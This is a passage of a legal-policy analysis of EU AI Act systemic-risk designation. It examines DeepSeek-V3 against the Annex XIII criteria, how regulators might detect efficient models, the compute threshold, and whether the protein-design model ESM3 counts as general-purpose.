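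If the Commission instead compared models with those above the threshold, as in Recital 111, DeepSeek-V3 would have been an easy case for designation because it beat Llama 3.1 405B on all four benchmarks in the trial.

But the comparison would become too easy to pass as more mediocre models cross 10^25 FLOP. If a candidate only had to beat the weakest of them, the Commission could designate a very large number of models, most of them harmless. The weakest model's provider might also have good grounds to contest its classification. It would be fairer to compare a candidate with several models above the threshold that clearly belong in the systemic-risk class.

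The Commission could also designate a model because it matches the most advanced models in one dangerous area, such as hacking. This would focus designation on the models that most need the extra duties, but it could be challenged because Recital 111 emphasises generality. The second premise is therefore plausible for those models, but a court would still have to confirm it.

### DeepSeek-V3 under the Annex XIII criteria

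DeepSeek-V3 is a good worked example because DeepSeek published the main inputs and independent researchers tested the model. The assessment below uses evidence from early 2025, before the Commission had the power to designate models.

| Criterion | Evidence | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Parameters | 671 billion in total, 37 billion active | For designation on the total, against it on the active number |
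| (b) Data | 14.8 trillion tokens, close to the amount for Llama 3.1 405B; quality and share of synthetic data unknown | Slightly for |
| (c) Training compute | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, plus any private synthetic data | Against |
| (d) Modalities | Text only; no official thresholds to compare with | Neutral |
| (e) Benchmarks, autonomy and tools | Score of 1.83, against 0.99 for GPT-4o and 2.79 for o1-preview; the trial did not test autonomy | For, depending on the reference model |
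| (f) Business users | Number in the EU unknown; anyone could download the weights | Unknown |
| (g) End-users | Number unknown | Unknown |

The case for designating DeepSeek-V3 depends on criterion (e), and the result under that criterion depends on which reference model is used. V3 was at least as capable as GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 405B, but clearly behind o1-preview, which had been available for three months when DeepSeek released V3. The low compute should not count much against designation, since it is the reason the Commission would be using this procedure. The number of parameters is not strong evidence either way.

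The four benchmarks showed that the model was strong in general, but they did not identify a systemic risk. A careful Commission would also have needed tests of the model's hacking and biology abilities, results with tools, and at least a rough number of EU users before deciding.

The same case for designating DeepSeek-V3 would fail in December 2026 if it relied on general capability, because the best models are now much better. The Commission could designate it only for its reach or for a specific danger, and the trial provides no evidence of either. The case for designating a newer model might be stronger, but the Commission would need equally detailed figures from the model's developer to assess it.

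### Finding the model in time

Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators investigate models that perform much better than expected for the training compute their developers declare. Benchmark scores tend to rise with training compute, so a regulator can estimate the expected performance. The proposal is mainly meant to catch providers that under-report their compute, but it would also find unusually efficient models, which are candidates for designation.

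DeepSeek-V3 would have stood out immediately because it beat a model trained with eleven times as much compute. Such a result has three likely explanations. The developer may have used more compute than it declared, in which case the presumption may apply. The model may be efficient, which makes it a candidate for designation. Or it may have memorised the test questions, which the AI Office could check by testing it on hidden questions.

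The method needs regular updates, because almost every new model looks efficient compared with models from two years ago. It also depends on compute figures, which many developers do not publish. Like any general benchmark, it would miss a model with only one dangerous skill.

Other monitoring methods in the same study work better for large training runs than for small ones. Regulators could keep a map of large computing clusters, or require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips for V3, while Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B. A system that looks for the largest clusters would probably miss DeepSeek's. The Commission would also need help from other governments, because about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe.

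Once the AI Office notices an open-weight model, it can start testing within hours, but the formal steps take longer. The office has two weeks to consider an alert and the provider has ten working days to comment, which adds up to about a month. With requests for documents and new tests, several months seems more realistic.

A serious objection to designating models that only just match the leaders is that the frontier will have moved on by the time the Commission acts. DeepSeek released R1 the month after V3, so a decision on V3 alone might have been out of date before DeepSeek received it. The Commission gained the power to designate models more than seven months after V3's release.

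The objection is weaker for the next such model because the Commission's powers and the panel are now in place. A model stays designated until the Commission reassesses it, so it only has to remain close to the frontier until the designation decision. Evidence of a specific danger stays relevant longer than a model's place in a general ranking, so the Commission should give priority to cases where it can show a concrete risk.

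### Staff, priorities and the will to act

The presumption may leave the AI Office with little time for anything else. Erben and colleagues projected how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP at three dates up to August 2026, with estimates ranging from 25 to 2,007. That range is too wide to be a useful forecast, but even 25 models would be a lot for an AI safety team of 38 people if each model needed a thorough evaluation.

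Proving equivalence for a designation would take still more staff time. *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (LexisNexis, February 2025) already referred to an "under-resourced Commission" and listed efficiency, distillation and reinforcement learning among the things that undermine the compute threshold. The AI Office's focus on the largest companies is reasonable after the incidents of last summer, but it suggests a small developer's model would have to look very dangerous to get the office's attention.

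The European Commission's willingness to designate models is harder to judge. It has made no known designation so far, but it may have found no suitable model, or it may have been waiting for the scientific panel and its own investigative powers. In the guidelines, the Commission promises a "collaborative, staged, and proportionate approach", which makes informal talks with a provider more likely than a sudden decision. Designating a small European company's model would also be awkward, because the Commission wants more such companies.

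If the Commission never designates a model, developers will have a stronger reason to stay below the threshold. Erben and colleagues warn that any compute threshold favours techniques that use less compute, whether or not they make models safer. One or two well-reasoned designations would show developers that a low compute figure does not guarantee exemption, and would take far less work than examining every model below the threshold.

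### Uncertainty for small developers

A developer can calculate its training compute, but it can't know in advance whether the Commission will find its model "equivalent". This uncertainty may make a start-up hesitate to release a capable model, or to tell investors what it will have to spend on compliance.

Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 10^25 FLOP, the compute threshold, cost roughly $7 million. Models below the threshold, which only designation can reach, would have cost less than that to train at those prices, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Complying with Article 55 could be a large expense by comparison.

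But large companies also make models with small training runs, as Alibaba did with Qwen2.5-72B. Since designation does not apply retroactively, the uncertainty is mainly about future costs. The Commission could reduce it by, for example, publishing benchmark scores below which it does not intend to designate a model for its general capabilities. Developers of ordinary models would then know that designation is unlikely, while the Commission could still designate models that pose a specific danger or have a very wide reach.

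A cautious developer can also prepare for designation. According to the European Commission, providers may sign up to the parts of the code of practice written for systemic-risk models even if their own models are not in that class. Signing up would not prevent designation, but the developer would already have much of what Article 55 requires in place.

### Weights that are already public

Designation works least well for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The Commission can require the provider to recall the model, but this does not delete the copies on private computers, and protecting the weights against theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them.

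The duties also do not pass to everyone who changes the model. The European Commission treats a company that modifies a model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For DeepSeek-V3, this would be about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Someone could teach such a model a dangerous skill, or remove its refusals, with a tiny fraction of that compute and have none of a provider's duties.

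Designation would still require the original provider to assess the risks, look for ways to reduce them and report serious incidents. The provider's findings could help the companies that host the model and alert governments to what it can do. The provider might also change its plans for the next version, which is probably the greatest benefit. If the provider has stopped developing models or ignores the EU, designation would achieve very little.

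This is a reason to designate open-weight models early rather than not at all. The provider should ideally test a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing the weights. But the Commission is unlikely to know about a model below the threshold before its release, so any designation of an open-weight model will usually come after the weights are public, when it is less useful.

### Lowering or replacing the threshold

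A lower compute threshold of 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered both DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B without any individual decisions. But it would also cover many older and weaker models, and developers with about $2 million to spend on computing could reach it. The Commission would have to keep lowering it as algorithms improved.

Erben and colleagues instead recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that the regulator can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Llama 3.1 405B would then fall below it. They answer the objection that small models can outperform large ones by arguing that the Commission can designate such models under Article 51(1)(b), so the threshold does not have to catch them. Their reply is sound in principle, but it assumes that designation works in practice. If the Commission raised the threshold and still designated no models, a larger number of capable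 models would escape the Article 55 duties than today.

The think tank CERRE (2025) criticises the Act's compute thresholds for measuring only one dimension and for departing from the original proposal's technologically neutral approach. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, calls for an alternative based on capabilities. But it supports compute as an imperfect measure for now, because benchmarks soon stop being useful and there is no standard way to use them.

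Heim and Koessler make the best case for keeping compute as a first filter. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can test the model or count its users. It costs little to calculate, and outsiders such as cloud companies can check it. It is also fairly hard to manipulate, since using less compute normally makes a model worse. Because compute costs money, the threshold spares most small developers. Heim and Koessler would use compute only to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would base the final safety requirements on more precise evidence, such as capability tests. They do not claim that compute measures risk well, and they accept that some models trained with little compute could present significant risks. They expect other laws to deal with part of that problem.

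Their argument supports keeping the threshold but does not show that it is enough. A filter applied before training will miss capabilities gained from a teacher model, clever fine-tuning or more computation during use. The regulator also needs a check after release, and designation is the one the Act provides.

If a delegated act added a benchmark score to the presumption, catching models below the compute threshold would depend less on individual decisions, because the AI Office would not have to discover every efficient model itself. But the Commission would still have to individually designate a model with average scores and one dangerous ability.

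## Biological models and the requirement of generality

The Commission can designate only a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk. Article 51(1), as quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), begins "A general-purpose AI model shall be classified", and this requirement applies to both routes into the systemic-risk class. A model without "significant generality" is therefore outside the class even if it meets every criterion in Annex XIII.

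The requirement of generality hardly matters for chatbots, but it matters a great deal for the specialised models that biologists use. In *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) examine ESM3, a model that designs proteins. They want its provider to have the Article 55 duties, but conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate the model at present.

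### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. ESM3, which the company EvolutionaryScale released in June 2024, works with a protein's sequence, structure and function together. *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the model was trained to fill in randomly hidden parts of each protein's description. A user can therefore enter what they know or want, such as part of a sequence, the position of some atoms or a keyword for the function, and ESM3 proposes the rest.

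EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* page describes an experiment with green fluorescent protein, which makes some jellyfish glow. The team gave the model the structure of a few amino acids from the protein's core and tested 96 of the proteins it proposed in the laboratory. One glowed faintly. ESM3 then generated another 96 from that one, including a protein about as bright as natural ones. Its sequence is only 58% identical to that of the closest known fluorescent protein, a difference that the company equates with more than 500 million years of evolution.

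ESM3 comes in three sizes, with about 1.4, 7 and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download a version of the smallest, but the company offers the larger two only through an API with safety filters.

### How much it could help an attacker

Qureshi and colleagues use a "biorisk chain", which divides a biological attack into seven steps from the first intention to the release of an agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of these steps easier: designing the agent, learning from tests, building the agent and turning it into a weapon. They rated each step "likely", "realistic possibility" or "unlikely" from ESM3's documentation, without taking measurements, and call these judgements subjective.

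Researchers disagree about how much such help matters. According to Qureshi and colleagues, Peppin and others (2025) consider current biological tools highly capable but unlikely to add to real-world risk, and argue that a tool would have to affect the chain on its own to make a meaningful difference. Qureshi and colleagues also cite Brent and McKelvey (2025) and a report by Luckey and others (2025) for the research institute RAND. Both teams consider it highly likely that AI will make malicious actors significantly better at developing chemical or biological weapons. But Brent and McKelvey write about foundation models in general, so their conclusion may not apply to a model that only handles proteins.

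Qureshi and colleagues answer Peppin with an argument from Sandberg and Nelson (2020), who showed mathematically that making several steps easier raises the chance of completing the whole chain. An attacker with a 50% chance at each of seven independent steps has about a 0.8% chance of completing all seven. If a tool raises the chance at four of the steps to 60%, the overall chance doubles to about 1.6%. But if the attacker has only a 1% chance at one of the other three steps, the same tool doubles the overall chance from 0.016% to 0.032%, which leaves an attack very unlikely.

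Much of the disagreement is therefore about the steps that software cannot make easier. Qureshi and colleagues accept that obtaining materials, getting into a laboratory and avoiding detection remain significant obstacles, and that their chain treats these as a single step. Their assessment is a good reason to test ESM3, but it could not be the Commission's basis for a designation, because a court would expect measured evidence.

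### Biological sequences in the annex, language in the guidelines

Two passages suggest that the legislators wanted to cover models like ESM3. Criterion (d) of Annex XIII gives biological sequences as an example of a model's inputs and outputs. Recital 110 includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks among the systemic risks, and mentions lower barriers to "weapons development". Qureshi and colleagues infer that the legislators did not have only human-language models in mind.

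This inference is weaker than it looks, because both passages make sense even if the Act covers no specialised biological model. Criterion (d) could apply to a chatbot that can also read DNA sequences, and an ordinary language model can lower barriers by explaining how to do things.

The Commission's guidelines, however, weigh against treating biological models as general-purpose. Under paragraph 17, the indicative criterion for a general-purpose AI model is that it was trained using more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Paragraph 19 explains that models use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." The guidelines' examples of out-of-scope models include those for playing chess and for modelling weather or "physical systems".

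ESM3 does not generate language in this sense. It accepts and can predict keywords for a protein's function, but these come from a fixed list of about 68,000 terms, and the model cannot process sentences. Qureshi and colleagues write that it receives no human-language input at any stage, which is slightly too strong because the model accepts these keywords.

It is less clear whether ESM3 models a "physical system". According to *Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures*, ESM3 does not explicitly model the physical constraints on proteins, but has learned patterns from evolutionary data. A supporter of designation could use this to argue that the exclusion does not cover ESM3. However, a weather model can also learn from past data without any equations of physics, and the guidelines still exclude it. The exclusion therefore seems to depend on how narrow a model's task is rather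 than on its method.

None of this is conclusive, because the European Commission says the criterion is "not an absolute rule". A model that does not meet it may still be a general-purpose AI model if it displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Its status then depends on what the Act means by generality, which the Act does not define.

### Two readings of "significant generality"

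On a broad reading, a model is general if it can do many distinct tasks within one field. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict a protein's structure from its sequence, find a sequence for a given structure, identify a protein's function and redesign existing proteins. Article 3(63) does not require the tasks to come from different fields. The European Commission accepts in its questions and answers that a model can be general within a single modality, if that modality is "flexible enough". Biologists already use the term this way. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* calls ESM-1b, an early predecessor of ESM3, a "general-purpose" protein language model.

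The best support for this reading is Recital 98. It says that models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data "using self-supervision at scale", should count as displaying significant generality. Self-supervision means that a model learns from the data without human labels. ESM3 learns this way by filling in hidden parts of proteins, and even its smallest version has more than a billion parameters. But taken literally, the recital would also cover a large weather model trained in the same way, which the legislators can hardly have intended.

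On a narrow reading, a general model must be able to work across different fields or kinds of thinking. Recital 99 supports this reading by describing models that generate text, audio, images or video, though only as a "typical example".

Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation*, turn a version of the narrow reading into a test. Their paper is another of the JRC's external studies. Drawing on psychological research into human intelligence, they select four domains:

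- attention and search;
- comprehension and expression;
- conceptualisation, learning and abstraction;
- quantitative and logical reasoning.

A model's score in each domain is the level of difficulty at which it succeeds half the time. The regulator would then average the scores, or require the model to reach a minimum score in, for example, three of the four domains.

ESM3 might pass the first step, which excludes models that cannot take instructions for flexible tasks, because the instructions do not have to be text. It would probably fail after that. Burden and colleagues would adapt the tests to each model's modality, but logical reasoning is hard to show in a protein, and they accept that some kinds of output are too limited to show competence in any domain. They also want to base the difficulty scale on how many people can solve a task, which would be hard for protein design because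 hardly anyone can design proteins unaided.

Burden and colleagues tried the test only on language models and do not set a threshold, though they discuss 4.0 as a reasonable value. Llama 3.1 405B averages 3.73, so with that threshold it would not be a general-purpose AI model, even though its training compute is well above 10^25 FLOP.

A court would probably prefer the narrow reading, at least for ESM3, because all five of its tasks can be described as one task, completing a partial description of a protein. Burden and colleagues point out that whether a model performs a "wide range" of tasks depends on what counts as a task, and the Act defines neither term. The Commission could therefore still argue for the broad reading, but it would have to argue against its own explanation of why language matters.

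### The compute figure for the open version

Qureshi and colleagues state that the smallest version of ESM3, with 1.4 billion parameters, took 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 771 billion tokens. They conclude that even this version exceeds the threshold of 10^23 by an order of magnitude. The rule of thumb for training compute gives a very different result:

6 × (1.4 × 10^9) × (771 × 10^9) ≈ 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP

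According to figures from Hayes and colleagues, training the largest version took 1.07 × 10^24 floating-point operations. Its data set contains 771 billion unique tokens, but it processed about 1.8 trillion tokens in training because much of the data was repeated.

| Parameters | Tokens processed | Training compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, shorter run | About 80 billion | 6.72 × 10^20 | 0.7% |
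| 1.4 billion, longer run | About 320 billion | 2.7 × 10^21 | 2.7% |
| 7.7 billion | About 550 billion | 2.47 × 10^22 | 25% |
| 98.5 billion | About 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10^24 | 1,070% |

The open version has 1.4 billion parameters. If its training took about as much compute as either of the two runs of that size, it used less than 3% of the 10^23 FLOP in the guidelines. It therefore meets neither the compute nor the language part of the indicative criterion. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), an earlier draft proposed 10^22 FLOP. The middle version would have exceeded that, but the open version would not.

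The corrected figure also weakens the argument from Recital 98. The Commission describes 10^23 FLOP as typical for a model with a billion parameters and a large data set, which implies nearly 17 trillion tokens. The open version was probably trained on no more than about 320 billion. That is a lot of protein data, but a provider could dispute that it is a "large amount" under the recital.

The version that anyone can download is not the most capable one. Qureshi and colleagues chose the open version for their assessment because it is the one a malicious actor could most easily copy, and they consider the core functions the same in all sizes. But Hayes and colleagues found that the larger models solve harder design problems, and that the gap widened after further training to follow prompts.

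For the open version, Hayes and colleagues also took precautions that Qureshi and colleagues do not discuss. They removed 10.6 million sequences from its training data, mainly from viruses and from organisms on a US list of dangerous agents and toxins, and disabled related keywords. They then tested how well the model's predictions of mutations' effects matched laboratory results. For viral proteins, the correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.17, while for other proteins it barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.45. Scientists who reviewed the model before its release all agreed that the benefits greatly outweighed the risks.

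These precautions do not prove that the open version is safe, since other people can train it further. But the Commission would have to test that version directly rather than infer its risks from those of the largest one. The largest version would be easier to designate, as it exceeds 10^23 FLOP and is more capable, but designating it would achieve less because the company already controls who can use it.

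### Four ways to close the gap

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies, which the EU could combine. Under the first, the Commission would read Article 3(63) broadly, treat ESM3 as a general-purpose AI model and designate it under Article 51(1)(b). They consider this the easiest short-term option because it requires no new legislation.

Designating ESM3 as posing systemic risk would be hard to defend in court. Besides proving generality, the Commission would have to show that ESM3 is equivalent to the most advanced general-purpose models, which can do many things that ESM3 cannot. It could use criterion (d) to limit the comparison to biology. But Qureshi and colleagues cite only the developers' 2024 paper to show that ESM3 is at the frontier in that field, and the Commission would have to compare ESM3 with the biological models available on the day of the decision. The Commission may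 depart from its non-binding guidelines, but EU courts would expect good reasons.

EvolutionaryScale could raise two further objections. The first is that Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the company released the open version of ESM3 for academic researchers. This objection is weaker for the larger versions, which the company also offers to industry. The second is that the company could rely on the transitional period if ESM3 was already on the EU market when Chapter V began to apply.

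The second remedy is to revise the guidelines, which the Commission can do alone. In its April 2025 consultation document, it already expected to update them in light of "evolving technological developments" (European Commission, 2025). Qureshi and colleagues suggest removing the language requirement, adding an exception to it, or introducing a test for models that do a wide range of tasks within one field.

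A test of breadth within a field is the most promising of these changes, because simply removing the language requirement could cover large models that only forecast the weather. But none of the changes would make the open version of ESM3 meet the indicative criterion, since its training compute is far too low. The Commission would also need a lower compute threshold for biological models. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* (2025), by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", so it should have no objection in principle to lowering the threshold.

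Under either remedy, any biological model that newly counted as general-purpose would come under Article 53, so its provider would need a copyright policy and a summary of its training content even if the model were harmless. Guidelines also cannot extend the Act, so a court could still reject the broader definition.

The third remedy is to amend Article 51 so that the Commission can designate any model that meets the Annex XIII criteria, general-purpose or not. This would remove the obstacle completely. Qureshi and colleagues call it robust but slow, and it would require more amendments than they suggest. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk through the capabilities of general-purpose models, and Articles 52 and 55 apply to the providers of such models, so legislators would have to amend those articles too. They would also have to limit the new power, for example to models for certain dangerous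 fields, or it could cover almost any specialised AI.

The fourth remedy is to use other EU laws. The dual-use export regulation, which controls goods with both civilian and military uses, covers some biotechnology but not the weights of biological models. Adding the weights would not prevent misuse inside the EU, as Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge. It would also do little about the open version of ESM3, because export controls generally do not apply to software already in the public domain.

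The proposed European Biotech Act is a better place for such rules. It could require developers of biological models to assess the models' risks whether or not they are general-purpose, and it could also cover laboratories and materials. This would partly answer Peppin's objection that software alone changes little. Qureshi and colleagues describe these biosecurity initiatives as at an early stage, so any such duty is probably years away.

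Until then, the AI Act covers part of the risk indirectly. Qureshi and colleagues warn that a language model without safeguards could give novices much of the knowledge they need to use ESM3. If that language model is in the systemic-risk class, its provider must assess and reduce this risk under Article 55, but EvolutionaryScale would have no such duty for ESM3 itself. Criterion (e) also lets the Commission consider a model's access to biological tools when deciding whether to designate it.
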